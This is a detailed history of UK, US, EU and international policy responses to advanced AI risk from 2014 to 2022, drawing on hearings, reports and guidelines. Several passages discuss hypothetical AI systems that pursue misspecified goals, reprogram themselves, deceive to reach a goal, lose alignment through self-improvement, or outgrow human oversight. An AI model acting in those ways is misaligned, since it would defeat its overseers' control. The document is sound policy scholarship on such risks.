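In 2017 the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, to conduct a single inquiry. The inquiry was much larger than the Commons one, with about 225 written submissions, 22 oral evidence sessions and 74 recommendations.

Bostrom appeared in the opening session with the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, according to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2015) also lists him as a witness to the Lords Digital Skills Committee in July 2014. His 2017 appearance did little to put existential risk before the peers. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?*, which criticised the peers' report, conceded in their defence that Bostrom "didn't go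 into the risks" as a witness. His institute had discussed the risks in writing and offered to help with policy.

*Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017), the Cambridge centre's submission, opened with the benefits of AI and argued that the committee should care about their distribution as well as their size. This was a sensible way to address a committee with broad interests, but someone who read only the opening would not have known that the submission came from specialists in human extinction.

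Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who sent the Lords five pages of written evidence, saw the subject differently. In 2010 she had helped to write British principles for robotics, which treat robots as tools and make people responsible for what robots do. On this view, the important task is to hold manufacturers and users to account, and talk of machines with their own aims can distract from that. Bryson (2018) wrote that she would have corrected two things in a talk by Bostrom had she spoken after him. Both were on the panel at a July 2017 meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?", according to the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Two all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs), which are informal groups of members without a select committee's powers, organised the meeting.

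The peers published their report on 16 April 2018 and judged that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This was reasonable as a statement of priorities, because biased software and misuse of data were already affecting people and ministers could act on them. But the peers were comparing these risks with the popular image of murderous robots, which is easier to dismiss than the argument about badly specified objectives. The urgency of the mundane risks also did not settle how much to spend on preparing for a larger one.

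The committee proposed five principles for a national AI code:

- AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
- It should be intelligible and fair.
- Nobody should use it to diminish people's data rights or privacy.
- All citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.
- Nobody should give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings.

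The last principle sounds closest to the concern about loss of control. The committee wrote that such power should never be "vested in" AI, so the principle applies to people who might choose to hand it over, for example by building an autonomous weapon. It is harder to apply to a system that acquires the power to deceive because deception helps it achieve a goal, without anybody having chosen to grant that power. In the same summary, *AI in the UK*, the committee also described dangers that come from people. It warned that they might misuse "well-intended AI research", and asked the government to consider how AI affects cyber security and how to protect data sets from sabotage.

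### The debate and the follow-up

The government replied on 28 June 2018, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and the Lords debated the report on 19 November. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) reproduces the minister's speech. The minister said Clement-Jones had given the government a "mixed scorecard", and defended the government's record by listing an independent review of the AI industry, an industrial strategy and the choice of a chair for a new AI Council.

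Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, also spoke. He had co-founded the Cambridge centre with Price and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn, and had chaired the July 2017 meeting. The long-term researchers therefore had an ally who could raise their concerns in the chamber without being invited to give evidence. Few other groups trying to influence AI policy had this advantage.

The Lords AI committee ceased to exist once it reported, so the House's Liaison Committee returned to the subject in December 2020. In *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, it recommended that a committee of Cabinet ministers commission and approve a five-year AI strategy. The national strategy that the government published nine months later included a sentence about taking the risk of non-aligned general AI seriously.

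## US congressional hearings and bills, 2016–2022

Congressional committees can draft and amend bills, while British select committees can only make recommendations, so a congressional hearing can lead directly to a law. Most hearings do not, and nobody has to publish a reply to the witnesses. The laws Congress later enacted are therefore the best evidence of whether members took in what they heard about general AI.

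### The Senate hearing of November 2016

On 30 November 2016, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", a hearing of the Senate subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. His office, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, described it as the first hearing in Congress solely on AI. The 2003 hearing at which Brad Sherman asked about superhuman intelligence was about nanotechnology.

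Greg Brockman of OpenAI, then a non-profit chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk, told senators in *Statement of Greg Brockman* that the field was moving from narrow AI systems to general ones. He used "general" to mean systems that had a range of abilities and could improvise when they ran into trouble, a lower standard than matching a person at every cognitive task. He asked the government to monitor the field, forecast its progress and predict when important applications would arrive. He also wanted developers to consider safety from the start, because the internet's designers had treated security as an afterthought and companies were still dealing with the consequences. His only specific safety proposal was for officials to meet industry regularly, and he did not explain how a general system might escape control.

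Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, discussed the technical problem in more detail in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016). He warned that learning systems could take harmful actions that nobody intended, and mentioned fears that they might alter their own operating parameters. He wanted the values guiding autonomous systems to match those of people and society. He suggested possible remedies, including mathematical proofs that a system will stay within set limits, monitoring while it runs, and the fail-safe design that engineers use elsewhere. These points followed long passages on hospital infections, road accidents and jobs. His recommendations to senators covered research funding, access to government data, ethical guidelines, privacy and training.

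At the hearing, Cruz asked when Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, would go online. According to Route Fifty (2016), Horvitz answered that current technology came nowhere near it, but that it would help to start on basic questions now, such as how to stop systems from updating or reprogramming themselves. Senators also brought up Musk's remark that building AI was like "summoning the demon", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). Brockman, whose organisation Musk co-chaired, thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to work on questions people could already answer.

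Such a wide forecast gave the senators no particular reason to hurry. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) noted that committee members seemed most interested in removing barriers to innovation. Cruz wanted the United States to stay ahead as China and others invested. Inverse reported that Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, asked what to do if a whole occupation suddenly disappeared.

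### The House Oversight hearings and *Rise of the Machines*, 2018

A subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform held three hearings on AI between February and April 2018. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired them, and Robin Kelly of Illinois was the senior Democrat. The last hearing, on public policy, is the most relevant to advanced AI risk. Its transcript, *Game Changers* (2018), lists six members as present.

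Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard, said that the phrase "AI safety" brought *Terminator* to mind and that the reality was usually subtler, "though the risk is still quite severe". He said researchers had barely begun to study the subject. Kelly, who asked questions first, spent most of the turn asking Buchanan about privacy, beginning with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had improperly obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users.

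Jack Clark of OpenAI called for a "measurement moonshot", a large public effort to track what AI systems could do. He thought this could give early warning of a dangerous capability, so regulators could act before it harmed anyone. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked whether the Commerce Department needed power to control AI exports, as it had for other technologies with military uses. Clark called this a question of "existential importance" to the world, but argued that export controls did not really apply because AI runs on consumer hardware and rests on mathematics that people learn at school. He preferred shared international norms about acceptable uses and safety.

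His argument is stronger for small systems than for the largest ones. Two months later, Brockman told another House hearing that OpenAI had needed around 10,000 machines for a single game-playing system. Although a government cannot stop teenagers from learning mathematics, it can restrict the sale of specialised chips, as the United States did with sales to China in October 2022.

Issa also asked whether companies that made powerful AI had a duty to build in safety mechanisms. Clark said they did, and mentioned the safety research teams at OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. He had just begun to discuss the harder problem of making sure everyone used such mechanisms when Issa interrupted with a remark about North Korea and turned to medical records.

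*Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018), published that September, presents the subcommittee's conclusions. It defines general AI as a system that can do more than one task and move between tasks by reasoning, but states that all its examples concern narrow AI. It identifies four challenges: jobs, privacy, bias and malicious use. Malicious use covers people using AI against others, for example through cyberattacks or faked videos, but not systems that cause harm while pursuing a badly specified goal. The report draws on Buchanan's testimony about privacy but does not list AI safety, which he also warned about, as a challenge.

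Clark's request had more success. Hurd and Kelly wanted a widely agreed standard for measuring the safety and security of AI products before any new regulation, and they supported efforts to track progress, but their main recommendation was more federal research spending to preserve American leadership. Roll Call's *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018) put the rivalry with China in its headline, although the forecast for 2018 that Hurd and Kelly quoted was about China's total research and development spending, not its AI ability.

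### The House Science hearing of June 2018

Members of the House discussed general AI most fully on 26 June 2018, at a joint hearing of two House Science Committee subcommittees. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence: With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018), opens with Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, in the chair. She distinguished narrow from general AI, quoted Musk's view that AI is a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and asked whether people might one day "lose control over machines of our own creation". She thought this sounded far-fetched but noted that scientists were discussing it. She added that her constituents cared about "less existential issues" such as cybersecurity, privacy and jobs.

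Brockman had become much more definite since 2016. He defined general AI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and argued that it might arrive sooner than people commonly expected. His evidence was that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have given a 12-fold increase in that time. He expected the faster trend to last another five years on existing types of hardware, for a further increase of more than 100,000-fold.

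He said nobody could confidently rule out that this would be enough to produce general AI, but he did not claim that it would be. He then named three dangers: machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people subverting systems already in use, and an economy growing out of control for its own sake. He explained the first, which is the central step in the argument about alignment, to the members in plain words.

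Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had just told the same members that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it ever came. Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked Persons and Brockman to explain why their views differed. Brockman repeated his figures. Persons replied that mimicking human intelligence is much harder than people think, especially when nobody has properly defined intelligence.

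Brockman was measuring the computing power that went into AI systems, but more of it does not guarantee any particular new ability. Persons was answering a claim about mimicry, but a system could outperform people at most paid work without thinking as they do. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, accepted Brockman's main point. He told the hearing that the algorithms had changed little since then but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking", so a huge leap was likely even without brilliant new ideas. He also noted that the experts behind Persons's report had met a year earlier, a long time in this field.

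Short on time, Lipinski cut Persons off and asked about jobs. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, later asked how far members should worry about the "worst-case scenario". Brockman said that thinking about general AI in 2018 was like thinking about the internet in the late 1950s, but that the changes might come much faster. Persons warned against letting science fiction drive the discussion. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also worked at Google, said in answer to a later question that her own "doomsday" would be a future in which the people building AI were still not diverse.

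Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked for a yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put the country in a very bad position. All three witnesses, a company representative, a government auditor and an academic, said yes. They could readily agree on this concern, and Congress already knew how to address it with funding. The full committee planned to take up two bills the next day, one to accelerate quantum research and the other to direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support AI development.

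### From the FUTURE of AI Act to the National AI Initiative

Senator Maria Cantwell and colleagues from both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act on 12 December 2017, the same day as a Senate hearing on machine learning (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Digital Decision-Making*, 2019). The bill defined artificial general intelligence as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behaviour. It would have created a committee to advise the Commerce Secretary on matters such as competitiveness, jobs, bias and privacy, but it never became law.

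In August 2018, Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, which created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress told the commission to consider American competitiveness, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military AI, including the risk that it could escalate conflicts. These military risks are serious, but they come from how states use AI against each other.

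The broadest AI law of the period was the National AI Initiative Act, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021 as part of another defence act, over President Trump's veto. It set up:

- an office in the White House to coordinate federal work on AI, and a committee of the agencies involved;
- an advisory committee of outside experts, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints;
- a network of research institutes with funding from the National Science Foundation;
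- a task force to plan shared computing power and data for researchers;
- a duty on NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

The Act's first aim is continued American leadership in AI research. Safety appears mainly in a list of qualities of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as privacy, fairness and transparency. But Congress also told the advisory committee to report on the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". This is more specific than the clause in the 2003 nanotechnology act because it assigns a named body to follow the subject.

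The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created no separate research programme on keeping highly capable AI systems under human control. Its advisory committee can describe progress towards general AI without saying whether anyone could control the result, and nobody has to act on its advice. The committee first met in May 2022 and published its first report a year later, so it had published no advice on general AI by the time ChatGPT appeared.

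### What the counts of bills and mentions measure

Stanford's *AI Index* offers a rough measure of congressional attention to AI. Its 2021 edition reported that mentions of AI in congressional documents more than tripled from the 2017–2018 Congress to the next. The 2022 edition counted one proposed federal bill on AI in 2015 and 130 in 2021. Only about 2 per cent of the bills proposed over that period became law.

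Clark, who had asked Congress to measure AI, helped to maintain the index. But counts like these measure how often politicians use a term, not what they have understood. A bill on retraining lorry drivers and a bill on controlling general AI would each add one to the total. Counting bills also hides the importance of large packages, such as the very long defence law that included the National AI Initiative Act as a small part. A count that covers only legislation omits testimony and members' follow-up questions.

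### Whether anyone told Congress

A few members of Congress heard about advanced AI risk before ChatGPT. Brockman described badly specified goals, Buchanan called the risk severe, and Representative Comstock raised the loss of control herself. But witnesses discussed the risk only briefly, among many other things, and asked for very little that would have constrained AI developers.

| What witnesses asked for | What Congress enacted by the end of 2022 |
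|---|---|
| Measurement and forecasts of AI progress (Brockman, Clark) | An advisory committee that reports on progress towards general AI, among other subjects |
| More public money for AI research (Brockman, Horvitz, Li) | Research institutes and higher authorised spending |
| Standards for safety and explainability (Persons) | A voluntary NIST framework, still in draft at the end of 2022 |
| Much more research on AI safety (Buchanan) | Safety as one quality of trustworthy AI, with no separate programme on control |

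The match is close except in the last row. The testimony may not have caused the laws, since companies, universities and federal agencies wanted many of the same things. But the match makes it less likely that members heard a clear plan for reducing the risk and rejected it. When Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked in June 2018 whether AI needed its own agency, Brockman said existing agencies were well placed to do the work.

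Foster suspected a more basic problem, that Congress lacked the technical expertise to deal with issues like AI. He was trying to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which had given members technical advice for decades until Congress stopped funding it in the 1990s. He asked whether anyone on the June 2018 panel thought Congress had enough expertise. Weber, who was chairing by then, joked that he could answer that one, and none of the witnesses said yes.

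## Expert groups and international principles, 2018–2021

In June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 outside experts to advise it on AI. Their first job was to write ethics guidelines. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group for the Commission, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that members argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting, and that no other topic caused as much discussion.

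The members published a draft in December 2018 and a final text in April 2019, and comparing the two shows how the argument affected the wording. Governments agreed on shorter sets of principles at the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO between 2019 and 2021. None of those principles mention general AI.

### The members and their rules

Thomas Metzinger (2019), a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the expert group's 52 members, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, also counted people from trade associations as industry and reached 26, half the group. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, complained to them that the software company SAP in effect had three seats, held by an employee, a lobby group and the expert group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.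 Jaan Tallinn of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was also a member, the centre reported.

The group had six months to write a draft and three more to revise it. Under its rules, members were to seek consensus and vote only if they failed to reach it. Anyone could refuse to sign and publish a dissenting opinion instead, but nobody did. However, the consensus covered the document as a whole, and according to a notice on the first page, members did not necessarily agree with every statement.

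### Section 5.5 of the draft

The draft by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence listed five "critical concerns". Four were about things governments or companies were already doing or developing: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, scoring citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth, section 5.5, was headed "Potential longer-term concerns". Members warned that they had not agreed on the list, and added a second warning that section 5.5 was "highly controversial".

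They began the section by conceding that all existing AI was narrow and needed skilled engineers to specify its targets. Looking further ahead, they saw possibilities that might be very unlikely but very harmful. This resembles the argument that Beckstead and Ord had made to the British government in 2014. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm a million times worse than an ordinary accident is, on average, as bad as 100 such accidents. But the members also wrote in a footnote that nobody could compute the probability of events this rare, so nobody could do this multiplication. Given this uncertainty, they asked only that people keep such risks in mind and spend money on reducing the uncertainty.

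They gave three examples, each with a footnote:

- Artificial consciousness, meaning AI with subjective experience, could create large amounts of suffering in machines. Members noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build it.
- Artificial moral agents would reach their own moral judgments and act on them, which could make it hard to keep people responsible for the results.
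- General AI that improves itself without supervision "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them".

The last of these is among the clearest statements of the control problem in any official document of the period. It describes a different way of losing control from the one Brockman explained to Congress, which was a badly specified objective. Here the designers give the first system the right values, but that system builds a more powerful successor, which builds another, and nothing guarantees that the values survive each step. If each redesign independently had a 99 per cent chance of preserving them, the chance that they survived 100 redesigns would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

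Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that a capable system would try to keep its goals intact, because a successor with different goals would be worse at achieving the current ones. If so, one could reasonably object that the chance of an error might fall as the systems became more capable. But a system could try to build a successor that shares its goals and fail. The first few systems, which would be the least capable, would face the same technical problem as the human designers.

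Grouping this example with the other two probably hurt its reception. A member who thought machine consciousness was nonsense had to accept or reject one section containing all three examples. The grouping also made it easy to repeat Tim Day's and Brad Sherman's mistake of treating consciousness as part of the danger.

Elsewhere in the draft, members discussed a related problem in ordinary systems. They wrote that more autonomous systems need more testing and stricter governance, and that systems must keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". In other words, a system that behaves well when people correct it often may not when they correct it less. The members did not connect this with general AI.

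### From the draft to the final text

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft over six weeks. Smuha describes general AI and artificial moral agents as the most blatant example of conflicting comments. The members were divided in the same way, and they could not use the comments to settle the disagreement.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-term concerns | A numbered section with four footnotes | One short paragraph with a footnote on the examples |
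| Likelihood and harm | Probability possibly very low, harm possibly very high | High impact, uncertain development |
| General AI, artificial consciousness and moral agents | Examples in the main text | Examples in the footnote, along with superintelligence |
| How a system could lose alignment | Explained in a footnote | Not explained |
| Proposed response | Consider the risks and pay for work to reduce uncertainty | Assess the subject regularly |
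| Members' disagreement | A notice that they had not agreed | "Some" members find the examples plausible, "many others" unrealistic |
| Ethical principles | Five, including "do good" | Four, without "do good" |
| Requirements for AI systems | Ten, with robustness and safety separate | Seven, with robustness and safety combined |

According to Smuha, most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed over whether general AI and moral agents were such risks. In the final version, the main text contains what nearly everyone accepted, and the footnote records the dispute.

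Under the compromise, the guidelines advised officials to assess long-term concerns regularly but did not specify which concerns to assess, or explain how a system with well-chosen values might lose them. Removing the alignment footnote therefore mattered more than removing the section number. Without the footnote, the guidelines only name general AI, in a list that many of the experts thought unrealistic.

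### Metzinger's account and the replies

Metzinger gave the fullest account of how the text changed. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and came up with several, including citizen scoring and research on autonomous weapons. He said industry members then pressed the group to remove the term from the whole document. Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

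Part of this happened before the group published a draft. The law firm Freshfields noted that an earlier, leaked draft had a section on red lines, which listed uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory", and that the group had replaced it with "critical concerns" by December. The final text still said that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that nobody should go ahead with a system in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But it left developers to decide when that was the case, instead of naming the forbidden uses as red lines would have done.

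According to Metzinger, the long-term section had different opponents. Klöver and Fanta report his claim that Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Neither represented a company in the group. Klöver and Fanta print no reply from either, so their report of the threat relies on his account alone. They also write that the section "disappeared completely" except for a footnote, but a paragraph also survived.

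Smuha's account supports the less dramatic part of this. She wrote that on the most controversial points, including general AI, members often did not divide by stakeholder group. She was defending a process she had coordinated, while Metzinger was attacking it, so their agreement on this point is fairly good evidence. Industry lobbying may explain what happened to the red lines, but it explains poorly what happened to section 5.5. Academics who worked on AI ethics and thought the scenarios too speculative for an official document seem to have been part of the decisive resistance to that section.

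Floridi came closest to replying in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, which cited a newspaper article by Metzinger among criticisms that "can be countered". He answered the charges that the guidelines were weak and too general. He argued that ethics can help shape new laws and guide people where there are none. He also preferred one authoritative European standard to the more than 70 competing lists of principles, from which companies could pick whichever suited them. He did not mention long-term risk or any threat to leave. He disclosed that he was a member of the group and that Google, which also had a seat, had funded some of his research.

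In the newspaper article, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and wrote that they ignored long-term risks, according to excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. But he also called them the best in the world on the subject, and he had signed them. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Late in the process, Häggström had helped Metzinger draft some text for the guidelines, but the group did not adopt it.

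Other ethicists raised objections that had little to do with superintelligence. Christiane Woopen chaired the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the Commission's standing ethics advisers. Research Professional News (2019) reported that she wrote to the Commission's president with "serious concerns" that early work on AI ethics seemed to treat technological mastery as an end in itself. Members who wanted more space for general AI therefore had to compete with critics who wanted better treatment of the ethics of existing systems.

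### Advice from Cambridge

The expert group had asked specifically for comments on section 5.5 of its draft, but Avin and Belfield mentioned neither that section nor general AI in *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote on behalf of Tallinn's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They asked the group to keep robustness and safety as separate requirements. By robustness they meant that a system is secure and can cope with errors, and by safety that it does not harm people, resources or the environment. They wrote that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy unless it was both robust and safe.

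Most of their other suggestions came from a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might misuse AI within five years. Avin and Belfield proposed, among other things:

- red teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- mathematical proofs that a system will work as intended;
- security features in AI chips that could restrict access to them or help with audits;
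- monitoring of hardware, skilled people, code and data, where feasible;
- an assessment of the risks before researchers publish sensitive work;
- protection for whistleblowers.

Several of these would also help with a system that was dangerous because of its own behaviour. Red teaming can uncover a harmful ability whether or not a human attacker plans to use it, and a government that monitors computing hardware may learn who is training the largest systems. Avin and Belfield may have thought practical measures were more likely to succeed than another argument about general AI. Their colleague Beard had taken a similar approach with the House of Lords in 2017 by opening with the benefits of AI. But because Avin and Belfield did not address section 5.5, the group did not hear a defence of it from one of the few research centres that specialised in the subject.

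The group combined robustness and safety anyway. It did cite the 2018 report in the final guidelines.

### The seven requirements

The members got from ten requirements to seven by merging four pairs, keeping transparency and accountability, and adding one on society and the environment. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them:

1. Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions and supervise the system.
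2. Technical robustness and safety: the system should be secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers should protect personal data and control its quality and who can use it.
4. Transparency: people should know that they are dealing with AI, understand its limits and get an explanation of its decisions.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias and make systems accessible to everyone.
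6. Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit everyone, including future generations.
7. Accountability: somebody should answer for the results, outsiders should be able to audit the system, and people it harms should have redress.

The first two bear most directly on advanced AI. The group described three kinds of oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision. A human "on the loop" helps to design the system and monitors its operation. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects, and decides when and whether to use it.

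If a system approves bank loans, a clerk in the loop could check each application, a supervisor on the loop could watch for unusual patterns, and a manager in command could stop using the system. All three depend on somebody noticing the problem and being able to act on it. This is a sensible assumption for loan software, but it may fail for a system much more capable than its supervisors. In that case, listing human oversight as a requirement states the aim without providing a way to achieve it.

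The robustness requirement had a similar gap. A system could be secure, accurate and reliable while pursuing an objective its designers had specified wrongly, and greater reliability would then make it more dangerous. A fallback plan would help only if people could still switch to it. Although the members had written the requirements with existing systems in mind, these were still useful for control because they gave officials an accepted reason to ask developers about shutdown procedures and testing.

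The guidelines were voluntary. In June 2019 the group published 33 recommendations on policy and investment. It asked the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns, and to consider mandatory audits, and oversight before use, for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. In July 2020 it turned the requirements into a checklist for developers to assess their own systems, and its mandate ended.

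The European Commission published a White Paper on AI, setting out options for a law, in February 2020. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Mark Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, two of the group's ethicists, wrote that the White Paper had disappointed many members. The Commission credits the group with the concept of trustworthiness and the seven requirements that guided its work on legislation, which led to the draft AI Act of 2021. The officials who drafted the act could turn the requirements into legal duties, but they could use very little of the paragraph on long-term concerns, which advised assessing the subject regularly.

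### The OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts

The 52 experts could record a disagreement in a footnote, but governments negotiating international principles usually delete a disputed sentence or weaken it until nobody objects. Suppose 40 governments want a line about losing control of AI and two refuse to accept it. If the negotiators delete the line, the published text looks the same as if nobody had proposed it. Such a text is good evidence of what even the most reluctant signatory would accept, but its omissions are weak evidence of what the other governments believed.

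The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019. A group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities did the preparatory work, and officials then negotiated the text. Its 36 members and six other countries signed up to the principles, which are not legally binding but carry a political commitment to follow them.

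The signatories agreed that AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable safety risk throughout their life cycle, in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. They also asked developers to manage risks continuously and keep records that let others trace a system's decisions. These provisions could apply to general AI but do not mention it. The definition of an AI system refers to objectives set by humans, and the text does not discuss what happens if those objectives are wrong. The signatories added only in 2024 that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

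Ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the OECD's principles almost word for word in June 2019, and their leaders welcomed the principles at Osaka later that month. The agreement brought in China, Russia and India, none of which had signed the OECD text. Their support for the passage on safety shows that rival powers could agree on a general standard of safe AI. The text contained no limits on more capable systems, so the agreement is not evidence that these countries would have accepted them.

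In 2020, a group of 24 experts drafted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture. Governments negotiated over the draft in 2021, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the final text that November. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part in the adoption.

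The recommendation is firmer than the European guidelines in some respects. Member states, including China, agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which is close to one of Metzinger's red lines. They also agreed that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and that an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. Like the Lords' principle against giving AI the power to hurt or deceive, the rule on life-and-death decisions covers only people who choose to hand over a decision.

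UNESCO's members looked beyond existing systems once, when they wrote that AI could in the long term challenge humans' special sense of experience and agency. This concern was about how people would see themselves alongside capable machines. The members did not discuss whether people could still control those machines.

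## American and British government strategies, 2016–2022

A national strategy is better evidence than international principles of what a government was prepared to do about general AI, because it states that government's own policy. The American and British governments both discussed general AI by name, five years apart. American officials also explained why they were leaving it largely out of policy. The House of Lords committee and others later set similar priorities with less explanation.

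### The White House report of October 2016

Between May and July 2016, White House officials and partners such as universities held five public workshops on AI, in Seattle, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, New York and Washington, D.C. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The Pittsburgh workshop was about safety and control. Officials also received 161 written replies to their request for comments. In October the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with 23 recommendations on subjects from open data to drones. A separate report on jobs followed in December.

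General AI took up about a page. The Council accurately summarised the fear that an intelligence explosion might produce machines people could neither understand nor control, and that if computers ran many critical systems, humanity could lose control of its destiny or die out. It contrasted this with the "more positive view" of many researchers, who expected AI to assist people and to operate safely because its designers had made it safe. These views are compatible, since people who worry about losing control also want safe assistants but fear that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe.

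The Council's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for long-term risks is to deal with present problems in security, privacy and safety, while paying for some research on the longer term.
4. Fears about superintelligence should therefore have little impact on current policy, and should not be its main driver.

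The conclusion combines a strong claim with a weak one. A concern can deserve staff and a budget even if it is far from the main driver of policy. The Council itself conceded that prudence called for "some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence.

### How far away general AI was

The Council based its timeline on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. In a covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years (before 2036).

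The rest of the report gives less support for this. A footnote mentions forecasts as early as 2030, 14 years after the report. The Council later cites the survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which half the respondents thought general AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. Spreading a 50 per cent chance evenly over the 24 years from 2016 would give about a 42 per cent chance by 2036. A forecaster could spread it unevenly, but calling general AI "very unlikely" before 2036 would mean putting nearly all of that 50 per cent into the last four years.

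The Council had good reasons to distrust early dates. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most put general AI less than 20 years away. Another review found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. But such a poor record also undermines the prediction that general AI was at least decades away, and supports giving a wide range of dates instead. The Council put that range in a footnote and included only the reassuring prediction in its covering letter.

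The Council's view was mainstream in 2016, but the Council was wrong to treat the timing as settled enough to support the rest of its argument. Some forecasters now expect AI to outperform top experts at almost every task within a few years.

In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, President Obama suggested watching for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing, in case the expected timing was wrong. Later generations could then see it coming and work out what to do. The Council similarly recommended that its AI subcommittee report regularly to senior officials on milestones, that the government watch for them in other countries, and that companies tell the government if one was likely soon.

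The advice was sensible, but it depended on companies volunteering the information. The Council noted that most basic AI research was still public and that competition might make laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor. It did not propose requiring disclosure. A warning would also help only if it came early enough for the government to act.

### Whether the same policies suit both cases

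MIRI, one of the organisations most worried about superintelligence, called the Council's policy recommendations on general AI reasonable. It may have been generous because the White House had just discussed its subject seriously and cited one of its papers. But Nate Soares of MIRI had given similar advice that summer, recommending technical research and advising against broad regulation, as did most respondents to the request for comments. The Council was not rejecting a detailed set of rules for general AI.

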